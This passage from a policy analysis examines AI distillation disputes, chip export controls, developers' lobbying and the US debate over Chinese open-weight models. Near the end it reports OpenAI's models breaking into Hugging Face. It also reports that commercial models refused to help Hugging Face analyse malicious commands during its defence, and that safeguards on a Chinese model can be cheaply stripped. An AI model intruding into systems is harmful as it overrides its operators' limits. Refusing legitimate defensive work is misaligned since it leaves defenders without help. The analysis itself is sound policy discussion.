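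He accepted that the position would change if distillers obtained the hidden reasoning a model produces before it answers, but said there was no evidence of this. However, Anthropic's February post said that Moonshot had tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning, and OpenAI has said it disrupted an effort to extract protected reasoning from its models and linked that effort in part to people associated with Moonshot. Toner also raised the possibility that a court could treat distillation as acquiring a trade secret by improper means if it lets a company recreate a competitor's training data.

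Distillers often break the terms of service, but a breach of contract is not normally theft. Sokhansanj argued that if it were, the idea of theft would have no limit.

He thought the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, was more promising. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the Act as covering people who enter parts of a computer system that are closed to them, but not people who misuse information they were allowed to see. A customer who trains a model on Claude's answers therefore probably does not violate the Act, but one who returns under a false identity after Anthropic has banned them may. On this view, the offence is using a false identity to regain access, whatever the customer does with the answers.

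### The case for calling it theft

People who call distillation theft can reasonably reply that the companies used false accounts to get the answers. In everyday speech, getting something valuable by lying about who you are is stealing. The Defend Trade Secrets Act makes a related distinction. It allows a company to take apart a rival's product to see how it works, but treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret.

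Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* adds that American developers spend heavily on training and recover the money by selling access, so they in effect subsidise any competitor that extracts their models' abilities cheaply and gives the resulting model away. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, said that Chinese models had progressed so quickly partly because of "theft via distillation".

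The economic argument is weaker than it seems, because companies often profit from a rival's expensive work without breaking the law. These companies were also presumably paying for their exchanges, since Anthropic listed payment methods among its evidence. The same article acknowledges that it is unsettled whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets, so it recommends against relying at first on the statute that punishes foreign theft of trade secrets. It prefers sanctions justified by national security, which do not depend on the answer. Its main concern is that abilities taken from American models will reach the Chinese military without the original safeguards, which could justify a strong response even if nothing was stolen.

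### Accusers who have copied others

Elon Musk complicated the accusation when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He acknowledged that his own company, xAI, had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and said that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". The first statement is fairly credible because it was an admission about his own firm. The second is weaker, since someone who has just admitted to a practice benefits from saying that everybody does it. The admission is still awkward for xAI, which Mahmood listed in his testimony to Congress among the American companies that had accused Chinese firms of distillation attacks.

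Musk also said Anthropic was "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". American developers trained their models on text from the internet, much of it without permission and in some cases possibly against the websites' terms. Authors and publishers are suing over this. If training a model on someone's words against their wishes is theft, many novelists have a complaint similar to Anthropic's.

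Just Security answers that the cases differ. The Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and they work in a country where commercial AI can pass to the armed forces. An American developer that infringes copyright can also be sued in an American court, while a judgment against a laboratory in Hangzhou would be hard to enforce. These differences are real, but they concern fraud, military use and enforcement, and none of them shows that training on another party's output is theft in itself. The charge of hypocrisy therefore weakens the case for calling distillation "theft" much more than it weakens the evidence, because whether DeepSeek opened false accounts does not depend on how Anthropic got its books.

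### How far behind China would otherwise be

Officials have more reason to act if distillation explains most of China's progress. According to one anonymous claim, Chinese developers would be more than 18 months behind the Americans without it, compared with six to nine months now. If so, distillation has shortened their lag by at least nine to twelve months, which is more than the lag that remains.

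The best evidence that distillation has a large effect is how quickly a distiller can react. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company that can start learning from a competitor's best work a day after release has an obvious way to stay close behind.

Other evidence points to a smaller figure. Just Security puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at about seven months. If distillation took a year off the lag, and Chinese companies have been doing more of it, the lag should have shrunk considerably. This is only a rough check, because tighter limits on chips may have widened the lag. Toner thought distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the main reason that Chinese companies keep up. She said it can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot be used to steal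 a whole model.

Pretraining builds a large model's basic abilities and needs enormous computing power. Post-training then refines how the model handles particular tasks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would mainly affect post-training for the smaller releases between flagship models. He thought the limits on computing power mattered more for the flagships.

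In the autumn of 2026, American companies tightened their defences against distillation, and some Chinese releases then slipped. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, the same month that Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres. One source said the model might not appear until early 2027 or later, and blamed the new restrictions. With both causes acting at once, it's impossible to tell how much each contributed to the delay, which so far is well short of a year.

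The 18-month figure also assumes that Chinese companies would have found no substitute for American models' answers. They would presumably have paid people to write examples, generated them with their own models, or learned from open-weight models. An estimate of what distillation is worth has to subtract what they would have gained from these alternatives, and nobody has published one that does.

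### What developers gain from the word

The most immediate gain is government help. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) described the April memorandum as the first major American response to Silicon Valley's complaints. The White House promised in the memorandum to share intelligence with developers and help them work together on defences. Help with working together is valuable because antitrust law makes competitors nervous about sharing information, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been sharing only limited information about distillation. Sokhansanj also favours this kind of help, and it would be just as useful if everyone called the problem account fraud.

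Sanctions would be worth more to American developers, because a ban on dealing with Chinese developers that offer similar products at lower prices would remove competitors as well as punish misconduct. The House bill would have officials consider distillers for the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, and would let the president freeze their American assets. So far the accusation has led to little of this. Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, reports that the White House held back from blacklisting DeepSeek before a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The stated grounds for the blacklisting had been DeepSeek's support for China's military and intelligence services. By mid-October the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity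 List over distillation, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

The third possible gain is control over what others do with a model's answers. Sokhansanj feared that if Congress defined distillation as trade secret theft to punish China, the definition would spread to private lawsuits, and developers could then stop American competitors from learning from their models. This remains a prediction, because the House bill creates no copyright or patent in a model's answers. But the bill does partly give a developer's contract the force of law.

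The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The querying must also get around access controls, use fraudulent credentials, or violate terms that forbid training on the model's outputs. A breach of terms that the developer itself wrote could therefore qualify. The bill's opening section lists model weights among the things that extraction attacks acquire, although ordinary queries do not yield a frontier model's weights.

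The bill's targets include any foreign person, Chinese or not, who carries out such an attack. Huizenga, its sponsor, kept that wording in an amendment he filed with the House Rules Committee in June. A French start-up that trained on Claude's answers against Anthropic's terms could in principle face American sanctions, while an American company that did the same to OpenAI could not.

Some supporters of the bill object to this as well. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, wants Congress to pass it but thinks federal sanctions should not depend on a private company's terms of service. She would require both account fraud and systematic extraction. She also notes that the government would probably rely on developers' unverified disclosures to decide whom to put on a public list of attackers. A developer could then write the rule, report the breach and provide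 the evidence. A separate House bill, introduced in October, would have federal standards officials work with industry to define a distillation attack, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

Developers may also gain, less obviously, when "theft" covers both copying a model's weights and distilling the model. If hackers copy the weights, people will ask why the developer's security was so poor, and Congress may require better security, whereas if a Chinese company distils the model, the developer is a victim asking for help. Toner warned that focusing too narrowly on distillation could draw effort away from other threats, and she gave examples of intrusions that closer checks on customers' accounts would not have prevented. In 2023 someone broke into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its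 technology. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

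## Export controls and lighter regulation as gains for developers

American developers have also cited China when asking for policies that would do little to stop anyone copying a model, including limits on the chips their Chinese competitors can buy and fewer rules at home. Both of these could be worth a great deal to the developers.

### How a chip control helps an American developer

A developer needs chips to train a model and then to run it for customers. A Chinese developer with too few has to train smaller models, run fewer experiments or make its customers wait. Liang Wenfeng complained that Huawei could supply only 8 percent of the chips DeepSeek needed, which suggests that the shortage is hurting the company.

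The H20, a chip introduced in 2024 for sale to China, is a good example. Existing controls didn't cover it, and in March 2025 Anthropic (2025) urged the White House to close the loophole. Anthropic wrote that the H20 was worse than Nvidia's H100 for the initial stage of training but very good at generating text. Developers now improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and the training process reinforces the ones that work, so a chip that generates text quickly speeds up both training and responses to customers. Without the H20, a Chinese developer will probably release its next model later and pay more to run its current one.

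An American developer gains if some customers then choose its model over the Chinese one, or pay more for it. OpenAI (2025) estimated that the cost of using a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold every 12 months. At that rate, the same capability costs about a third as much after six months, so a developer can charge most for a model while it is new. A control that keeps a cheap Chinese substitute off the market for another six months protects the developer from that competition during this period. Export controls may also make it easier for American developers to get chips. If chipmakers are selling everything they can make, American developers can buy the chips that China can't.

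The effect on prices is an inference from ordinary economics, and it may be modest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another, so none of them can charge what it likes because DeepSeek is short of chips. The advantage may also be temporary. Xiao wrote in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that tighter controls were speeding up China's efforts to build its own AI industry, although a vice-dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing has reasons to say that controls backfire. Even a modest gain is still attractive to developers, because the lost sales fall on chip sellers such as Nvidia.

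### The security case for the same control

Anthropic's security argument starts from the same shortage. The company expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, as soon as late 2026 or 2027. If such systems could help an adversary build weapons or attack computer networks, the United States would want to have them first and have time to prepare. Anthropic wrote that chip controls "will slow adversarial development of powerful AI".

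Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (April 2025) described America's advantage in computing power as "essential for national security and economic prosperity". An export control can serve both aims, because delaying a Chinese model delays it for both the Chinese army and paying customers. A developer's support for export controls is therefore poor evidence of its motives.

Theft comes into this argument only indirectly. Anthropic pointed out that a trained model is the product of the chips that the United States denies to China, so a thief who takes the model gets around the controls. It wrote that one successful theft could "significantly harm the entire export control regime". That is a good reason to protect the weights, but not to restrict chips. Anthropic also acknowledged that the controls make American models more tempting to steal, which someone worried only about theft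 might count against the controls. The best reply is that the chip shortage they create also limits how widely a thief could use a stolen model.

### What developers asked the White House for

Anthropic was answering a public consultation on the Trump administration's planned AI Action Plan. NITRD, a federal office that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses. Just Security found that the submissions converged on energy, export controls and a federal law to pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, instead emphasised their disagreements, including over how to counter China.

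The companies' disagreements over chips followed their businesses quite closely. In January 2025, the Biden administration had issued its Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Trusted allies got easy access to American chips, China and other adversaries got almost none, and most other countries got a quota. Google rents out computing power around the world, and its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) objected to "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers, move more countries into the top one, and abolish national caps on computing power.

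Anthropic, which doesn't sell cloud computing, wanted a tighter rule. It thought that letting buyers in middle-tier countries order up to 1,700 H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review invited smuggling. It also wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington before they could host more than 50,000 American chips. Meta, which gave its models away, focused on keeping controls off open models, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*.

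A company can benefit from a position and still be right. But these companies had much the same public information about China and divided along commercial lines, which suggests that security alone did not decide their positions.

Few of the requests depended on the threat of theft. The main ones are below, with a judgement on how well each follows from that threat and from competition with China in general.

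| Request | Made by | Follows from theft? | Follows from competition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government intelligence on threats to developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Yes | Partly |
| Better security for AI data centres and weights | OpenAI, Anthropic | Yes | Partly |
| Ban on selling H20 chips to China | Anthropic | Indirectly | Yes |
| Faster approval of power lines | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Barely | Yes |
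| Pre-emption of state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | No | Weakly |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google, Meta | No | Weakly |

The entry for power lines is "barely" because Anthropic did connect power supply to theft. It wanted the United States to add 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027, and warned that developers who couldn't get enough electricity at home might move their work to authoritarian countries, where their weights would be easier to steal. That could happen, but if theft were the main worry, it would be simpler to ban developers from keeping their best weights in those countries.

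### Copyright and state law

OpenAI argued that Chinese developers would train on whatever data they liked, copyrighted or not, and that if American developers could not do the same, "the race for AI is effectively over". It wanted the government to support the view that training on copyrighted work is fair use, the legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. OpenAI called this a matter of national security.

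This argument draws on China's reputation for ignoring intellectual property, but it doesn't require anyone to steal an American model. The proposed remedy would itself let American companies use other people's intellectual property without permission.

Competition is a reason to give American developers the data, as OpenAI requested, but not to give it to them free. Congress could let developers train on any book as long as they paid the author. How much this would handicap them depends on the price, which OpenAI didn't estimate.

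Google made a similar request without bringing in China, wanting to avoid "unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations with data holders". Meta wanted an executive order declaring that training on public data is fair use. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* described this as crucial against copyright lawsuits. A company facing lawsuits from authors would want such an order even if China had no AI industry.

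The argument for pre-emption has a little more to do with China. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills introduced in state legislatures by early March 2025. It argued that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones, and that this gives China an advantage. Google complained of "a chaotic patchwork of state laws", and IBM asked for pre-emption too, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). Complying with dozens of different laws would take developers time and money, but one strict federal law would also get rid of the patchwork. OpenAI instead proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would protect participating companies from state rules.

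OpenAI asked for relief from state regulations that "focus on frontier model security". The threat of theft is, if anything, a reason to refuse, because a state that required developers to secure their models properly would make those models harder to steal.

Anthropic asked for neither of these things in its national-security recommendations.

### Using distillation to argue for chip controls

In July 2026 Anthropic linked copying more closely to chips. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security policy, told the Aspen Security Forum that the United States led China by six to nine months, and that without distillation the lead could have been "a year to 18 months" (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). On his figures, distillation has halved the American lead. His estimate of the lead without distillation is lower than the anonymous estimate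 of more than 18 months, but it also comes from a company that was urging tighter export controls.

Even if the figure is right, chip controls address distillation only indirectly. When a Chinese company queries Claude, the answers come from computers that Anthropic owns or rents, so limiting China's chips doesn't stop the queries. It does limit what the company can do with the answers, because training a model on them and running it for customers both take chips. Closing the accounts is a more direct remedy, and Chhabra said Anthropic was doing this to "millions of accounts per week".

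That number is hard to reconcile with the four campaigns the company had described by June, which involved about 50,000 accounts in all. Distillation may have grown enormously since then, or Chhabra may have used a much looser definition of an account that helps distillers.

### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that talk of a race with China shields the AI industry from regulation. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that governments should put off safety rules until their country has won the race. Abiri thinks the idea survives because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

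The sacrifice makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, if rules slow developers enough to matter, and if arriving first makes a country safer overall. Abiri's strongest evidence is against the first condition. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. If leads last only months, Abiri argues, a country that gives up safety for one accepts permanent risks for a temporary benefit.

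The website's votes probably understate the gap, because two models can be equally pleasant to talk to while one is much better at difficult work. In July 2026, Chhabra still put China six to nine months behind, which fits Abiri's claim that leads last months rather than years.

Abiri also considers chip controls fairly ineffective, partly because a study of thirty semiconductor companies found no sign that controls had reduced their innovation. But chip companies face different problems from an AI developer that can't get enough chips. A narrow gap doesn't show that the controls failed either, since it might have closed without them.

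Abiri's claims are also in some tension with each other. If good regulation does developers little harm and may even help them, as Abiri maintains, they have less to gain by avoiding it. Companies may be wrong about their own interests, or they may fear lawsuits more than delay. The second explanation fits OpenAI's proposal, which included protection from liability under state law.

Abiri's evidence about Anthropic is weaker than it looks. The article quotes the company's call to eliminate "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment" as part of the industry's case for regulatory relief, but in Anthropic's submission the sentence continues "at the federal agencies". Anthropic was asking the government to make it easier for federal staff to use AI. It would profit from that as a supplier, but it wasn't asking for weaker rules on developers.

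Supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation warned that the United States would lose to China without it. The House passed the moratorium in May 2025, but it did not become law. Abiri sees a similar dynamic in China, where the government dropped a plan to license every generative AI service from its 2023 rules but kept its controls on content. Chinese developers may therefore also gain from the idea of a race.

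### Burdens that developers asked for

Some of Anthropic's requests are hard to explain as attempts to escape regulation. It wanted to preserve the government's AI Safety Institute. It also said that if evidence showed AI posed critical national security risks, "developers like Anthropic should be required" to test for them. When the Action Plan came out in July 2025, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* called for strict export controls and for transparency standards for AI development that Anthropic would also have to meet.

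Its requests on theft itself were milder. It wanted the government's standards agency to write security standards for the computers that train and run AI, and government contracts to reward companies for better security. It did not ask for a law requiring every frontier developer to protect its weights. Most of its other requests, such as faster security clearances and shared intelligence about hackers, would help developers more than burden them.

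A rule that requires testing can also benefit a developer that already tests its models carefully, because it loses little while competitors that don't will have to spend money to catch up. So these requests are decent evidence against the idea that Anthropic uses China only to avoid rules, but they don't show that it is indifferent to profit.

Developers also accept some lost business in China. OpenAI proposed a tiered system that would deny China and its allies access to what it called "democratic AI systems", which would include its own, and Anthropic bans the use of Claude from China. Beijing already blocks American AI services, which limits the loss.

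### Who has won the argument over chips

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that economic interests have taken over chip policy because the government never defined the danger it was trying to prevent. Officials worried about AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, but wrote rules about computing power, which is far easier to measure. Biden's 2023 order covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the export controls covered chips above a certain performance. Nobody specified what harm would follow if these limits were looser, so they became open to bargaining.

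Gupta and Reddie's main example is the Diffusion Rule. Within four months of issuing the rule, and under a new president, the Commerce Department announced plans to withdraw it. The department cited the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy but, by their account, did not discuss the military uses the rule was supposed to prevent. In December 2025 the administration loosened controls further by allowing approved Chinese customers to buy Nvidia's high-end H200 chips, with the government taking a share of the revenue.

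A clear definition might not have saved the rule, because a president who wants to sell chips can override a precise rule too. But the sequence of events shows that money influenced the policy, and that the developers who wanted tighter controls lost this time. The White House approved the sale of a better chip to China nine months after Anthropic asked it to keep the H20 out.

Gupta and Reddie also think that rules based on computing power favour large companies, which can afford the paperwork and secure buildings that small laboratories can't. Their claim is doubtful for Biden's order, because a laboratory that could afford 10<sup>26</sup> operations was not small. It is more plausible for the Diffusion Rule's quotas, which could have left developers in many countries renting AI from American companies instead of building their own.

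They also dispute the security case for export controls. Ukraine's army uses cheap hardware to run AI models roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, and researchers have found a Chinese-made set of images for training software to spot radar and missile equipment on American destroyers. Limits on the best chips do little to restrict military AI of this kind, though they matter more for large models such as Mythos.

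American policy has both loosened and tightened since the H200 decision. In April 2026 the commerce secretary said that China had bought none of the newly available chips, which suggests that the looser rules had done American developers little harm. By July members of Congress were preparing bills to restrict China's access to advanced chips and to the machines that make them. The November restrictions on overseas data centres made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips there that they could not import. If the restrictions did delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5, an American competitor would welcome the delay, whatever Washington's reasons for imposing them.

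## The theft argument in the dispute over open-weight models

Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model, because its developer has already published the weights. Opponents of publication have therefore argued that publishing gives China what it would otherwise have to steal. Other people, equally convinced that China steals, have concluded that American companies should publish more.

### Two conclusions from one premise

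The argument against publication is that the Chinese state wants the best American models, so American developers should keep them closed. Anyone in China with enough chips can run a published model the same day. To get weights that a developer keeps secret, China has to hack in or recruit an insider, which takes time and may fail. The argument depends on developers being able to keep the weights secret, at least until the model is out of date.

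On 23 July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay to go with Llama 3.1, the company's new open-weight model. According to South China Morning Post's *Meta’s Zuckerberg puts faith in open-source AI to maintain US lead*, he wrote that closing models to keep them from China "will not work and will only disadvantage the US and its allies". He argued that America's adversaries were "great at espionage" and that a model that fits on a thumb drive is fairly easy to steal. If every leading model were closed, he argued, a handful of large companies and foreign spies would have them, but other Americans would not.

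This argument holds only if theft is nearly certain and quick. If China has a 60 percent chance of stealing a closed model while it is still useful, publishing the model raises China's chance of getting it to 100 percent, so secrecy has some value. Developers can also lower the chance of theft by spending more on security. A spy who steals a model has good reason not to share it, whereas publication also gives it to criminals and every other government. A Chinese company can build a lawful business on a published model but would risk sanctions if it sold a stolen one.

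The leaked security ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic give Zuckerberg's premise some support. But someone who accepts the premise could just as well demand better security. Zuckerberg's case for publication also requires that the benefit to American researchers and companies outweigh whatever secrecy still achieves. If that benefit is large enough, publication may be worthwhile even if China steals nothing.

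His conclusion suited Meta. Chinmayi Sharma, who teaches law at Fordham University, notes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) that the company's open models ultimately support its advertising business. Meta could give Llama away without losing its main income, but OpenAI could not do the same with its best models.

The investor Marc Andreessen made the point about weak security a few months before Zuckerberg. In March 2024 he compared the security of American AI labs to Swiss cheese, according to Fortune (2024), which discussed his remarks alongside the story of the Soviet spies who got into Los Alamos. His criticism on its own is an argument for better security. a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), a summary of his business partner's views on their firm's website, goes further and argues that secrecy mainly handicaps Americans. It calls keeping secrets "always a delusion", because Google and OpenAI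 employ so many Chinese nationals, and blames closed models under President Biden for locking American innovation "behind walls".

Neither half of that argument is convincing. Employing many Chinese nationals is different from employing many spies, and even Linwei Ding, who did steal from Google, is not known to have taken any weights. Meta published Llama 3.1 while Biden was president, which counts against the claim about walls.

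Andreessen had also noticed that mentioning China was useful in an argument. In July 2023 he said that his conversations about AI with the "exact same person" in Washington would "go very differently" depending on whether anyone mentioned China, according to Mollman (2023). In securitization theory's terms, he had learned what his audience responded to. The remark doesn't show that he was insincere about China, since people often lead with the most persuasive of their honest reasons.

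### Kimi K3

People arguing about open models in 2024 assumed that the ones worth having were American, but by October 2025 that was no longer safe to assume. Nolan (2025) reported in *Open-source AI is ‘China’s game right now’* that Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, called open-source AI "China's game right now" and thought this was a problem for the United States and its allies. Midha hoped that new American open models would regain the lead.

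Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. Sharma wrote that independent measures placed the model within one generation of the American frontier. The main question in Washington then changed from whether Americans should let China have their models to whether Americans should be allowed to use China's.

On 22 July, within hours of the White House accusing Moonshot of distilling K3 from one of Anthropic's models, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP". Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, pointed out that the conduct the government described had little to do with open weights. The government had accused Moonshot of fraudulently accessing an American service and using export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. Moonshot could have done both without releasing K3's weights, and it did not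 release them until five days after Bessent spoke.

A better way to connect the two complaints is to argue that publishing a model's weights makes the consequences of distillation harder to reverse, even though it doesn't turn distillation into theft. If a Chinese company copies an American model's abilities and sells access to the result, a court or a sanctions office can at least act against the seller. Once the company publishes the weights, those abilities can't be withdrawn.

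The administration reportedly considered putting Moonshot on the Entity List and making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models.

### Dean Ball's argument and the reply about dumping

In a widely shared response to K3, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who had become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made an economic argument against open-weight models that didn't depend on theft. He called them "inherently decelerationist". Companies spend billions on training because they expect to charge for the result, he argued. If customers can soon get something almost as good for free, investors will stop funding the next model, and progress will slow. Ball thought this would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI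 as public infrastructure. He was giving a personal view, and he did not explicitly ask the government to regulate Chinese models out of existence.

The argument would apply equally to Meta or to a Chinese company that had never opened a false account. It holds only if customers would leave the best model for a slightly worse free one, and if developers could not recover their spending another way.

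Stout replied that as products become more alike, they turn into commodities, and businesses make their money elsewhere. Linux, a free operating system, became the foundation of Android and of much of the cloud-computing industry. He also thought Ball was contradicting himself, because customers will keep paying for the best models if they are much better than the free ones, and if they aren't, the extra money wasn't worth spending.

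A model can be worth far more than it cost to train and still lose money for its developer if everyone else can get an equivalent one six months later. Governments grant patents to address this problem. But Ball hasn't shown that the problem is severe for frontier AI, and he says himself that frontier models remain valuable.

Stout thought a complaint about trade was more plausible. Ball had attributed China's open models partly to the country's "normal" strategy of "aggressive exports". If a state-backed company sells abroad below cost and damages an industry there, this is dumping under trade law, and the injured industry has to produce evidence. Stout wanted American developers to produce that evidence instead of relying on talk of security. He doubted that they could, because a company that gives its product away has no obvious way to raise the price later and recover its losses.

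His doubt is weaker than it looks. American anti-dumping law doesn't require that a seller recover its losses, which is a test from antitrust law. Chinese developers also have ways to make money from free models. K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot, whose revenue from paid access has reportedly tripled since the release. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models and rents out the computers to run them. But these practices aren't proof of dumping, since American companies do similar things, and Meta's Llama licence has a commercial restriction of its own.

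If the problem is dumping, the usual remedy is a tariff, which is hard to charge on a free download. If the problem is account fraud, the company running the service can see the accounts, payments and pattern of questions long before any regulator can. Stout feared that restricting open models instead would protect American developers from the consequences of their own poor security.

### The comparison with Huawei

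Many people in Washington prefer to compare Chinese models to the cheap Huawei equipment that American phone networks bought and then had to remove. Seven senators made the comparison when they urged the Commerce Department to scrutinise the models. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China also made it in a joint report on 20 November.

Sharma thinks the comparison fails for the weights themselves. A country that downloads a model can copy it and run it on its own machines, and the developer can't switch it off. She thinks the comparison works much better for everything around the weights. A government that adopts a Chinese model may end up with Chinese chips, Chinese cloud services and engineers trained on both, and it will want the next version. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a data format that it said was designed for the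 coming generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had its next major model running on the day it was released in spring 2026.

So far the dependence is easy to reverse. Sharma acknowledges that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and that a ministry using a Chinese model could switch to an American one within months. She proposes that the United States offer better open models of its own, along with computing power and financing. Neither the ease of switching nor her proposal depends on whether Moonshot copied Claude.

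The two House chairmen drew a more alarming conclusion from the same fact about weights. They argued that because anyone can copy, adapt and rename a model, it will be harder to find and remove than a radio on a tower. They also raised theft again, writing that Beijing was using "stolen intelligence" to close the gap with America. Yet their third finding was that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models, presumably for payment.

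The chairmen also found that the United States had no open-weight model that matched the Chinese ones on price and performance. In their first group of recommendations, they proposed building an American alternative. If that model is also open-weight, China will be able to download it, which is what opponents of publishing weights objected to.

### Open models in attack and defence

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used AI to investigate. It first tried American models through their developers' commercial services. Sherman (2026) explains in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that these services refused to examine the malicious commands because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone launching one. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company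 Zhipu.

Sherman argued that a ban on Chinese models would have left an American company less able to defend itself. That seems right in this case. But Hugging Face benefited from being able to run the model itself, without another company's restrictions. A good American open model would have offered the same benefit, and a closed one might have too, if its developer had a quick way to approve people doing defensive work.

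Attackers also value the freedom that open-weight models give their users. The House Homeland Security Committee described breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The committee also said that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model for a few thousand dollars of computing. It cited an unnamed American developer's finding that this model could write complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The developer competes with Zhipu, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but the government's standards agency also called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity released so far. These capabilities are a serious argument against publishing such a model,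 and the argument would be equally serious if an American company had built the model without stealing anything.

### Who would gain from restrictions

The groups below would gain or lose in different ways if the United States restricted Chinese open models. The effects are inferences from how each group makes money.

| Group | Main income | Likely effect of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Access to closed models | Fewer cheap competitors |
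| Meta | Advertising | Little at first, but the rules might spread to its own open models |
| Nvidia | Chips | Fewer models for customers to run |
| Microsoft and other cloud firms | Renting out computing power | Lost business, and perhaps liability for what they host |
| Start-ups and apps | Products built on models | Higher costs, and perhaps a rebuild |

Start-ups and app companies have the most to lose immediately. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on one of Moonshot's. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash has deployed several families of Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

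The table simplifies Nvidia's position. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open-weight model in October 2026, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou. A rule against all open models would hurt Nvidia, but one against only Chinese models would also remove some of Reflection's competition.

The Chinese government has changed sides most clearly. It had ordered the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", but in October 2026 it proposed export controls on the country's most advanced models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists the draft's thresholds, which include 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training, two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and a place in the world's top ten. Foreigners could still use some of the models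 through websites and paid services, much as OpenAI and Anthropic offer theirs. This suggests that Chinese officials now find the argument against giving weights away attractive. The rules were not final, and the consultation was due to run until 15 November.

The American debate has changed mostly in which open models it is about. People who warned in 2024 that publishing model weights would help China were worried about Llama. Two years later, the House chairmen wanted more American open models because they feared Chinese ones.

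### What the United States had adopted by December 2026

As of early December, no American law or order banned private companies or individuals from using Chinese open-weight models. Sharma noted in September that every restriction Congress had enacted worked through government purchasing. For instance, a December 2025 defence law gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems.

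The main addition in 2026 was a Department of Homeland Security order requiring civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek products and stop buying them. The secretary signed it on 24 July, between the announcement of K3 and the release of its weights, but the department didn't publish it until October. It also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models, though not private use, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

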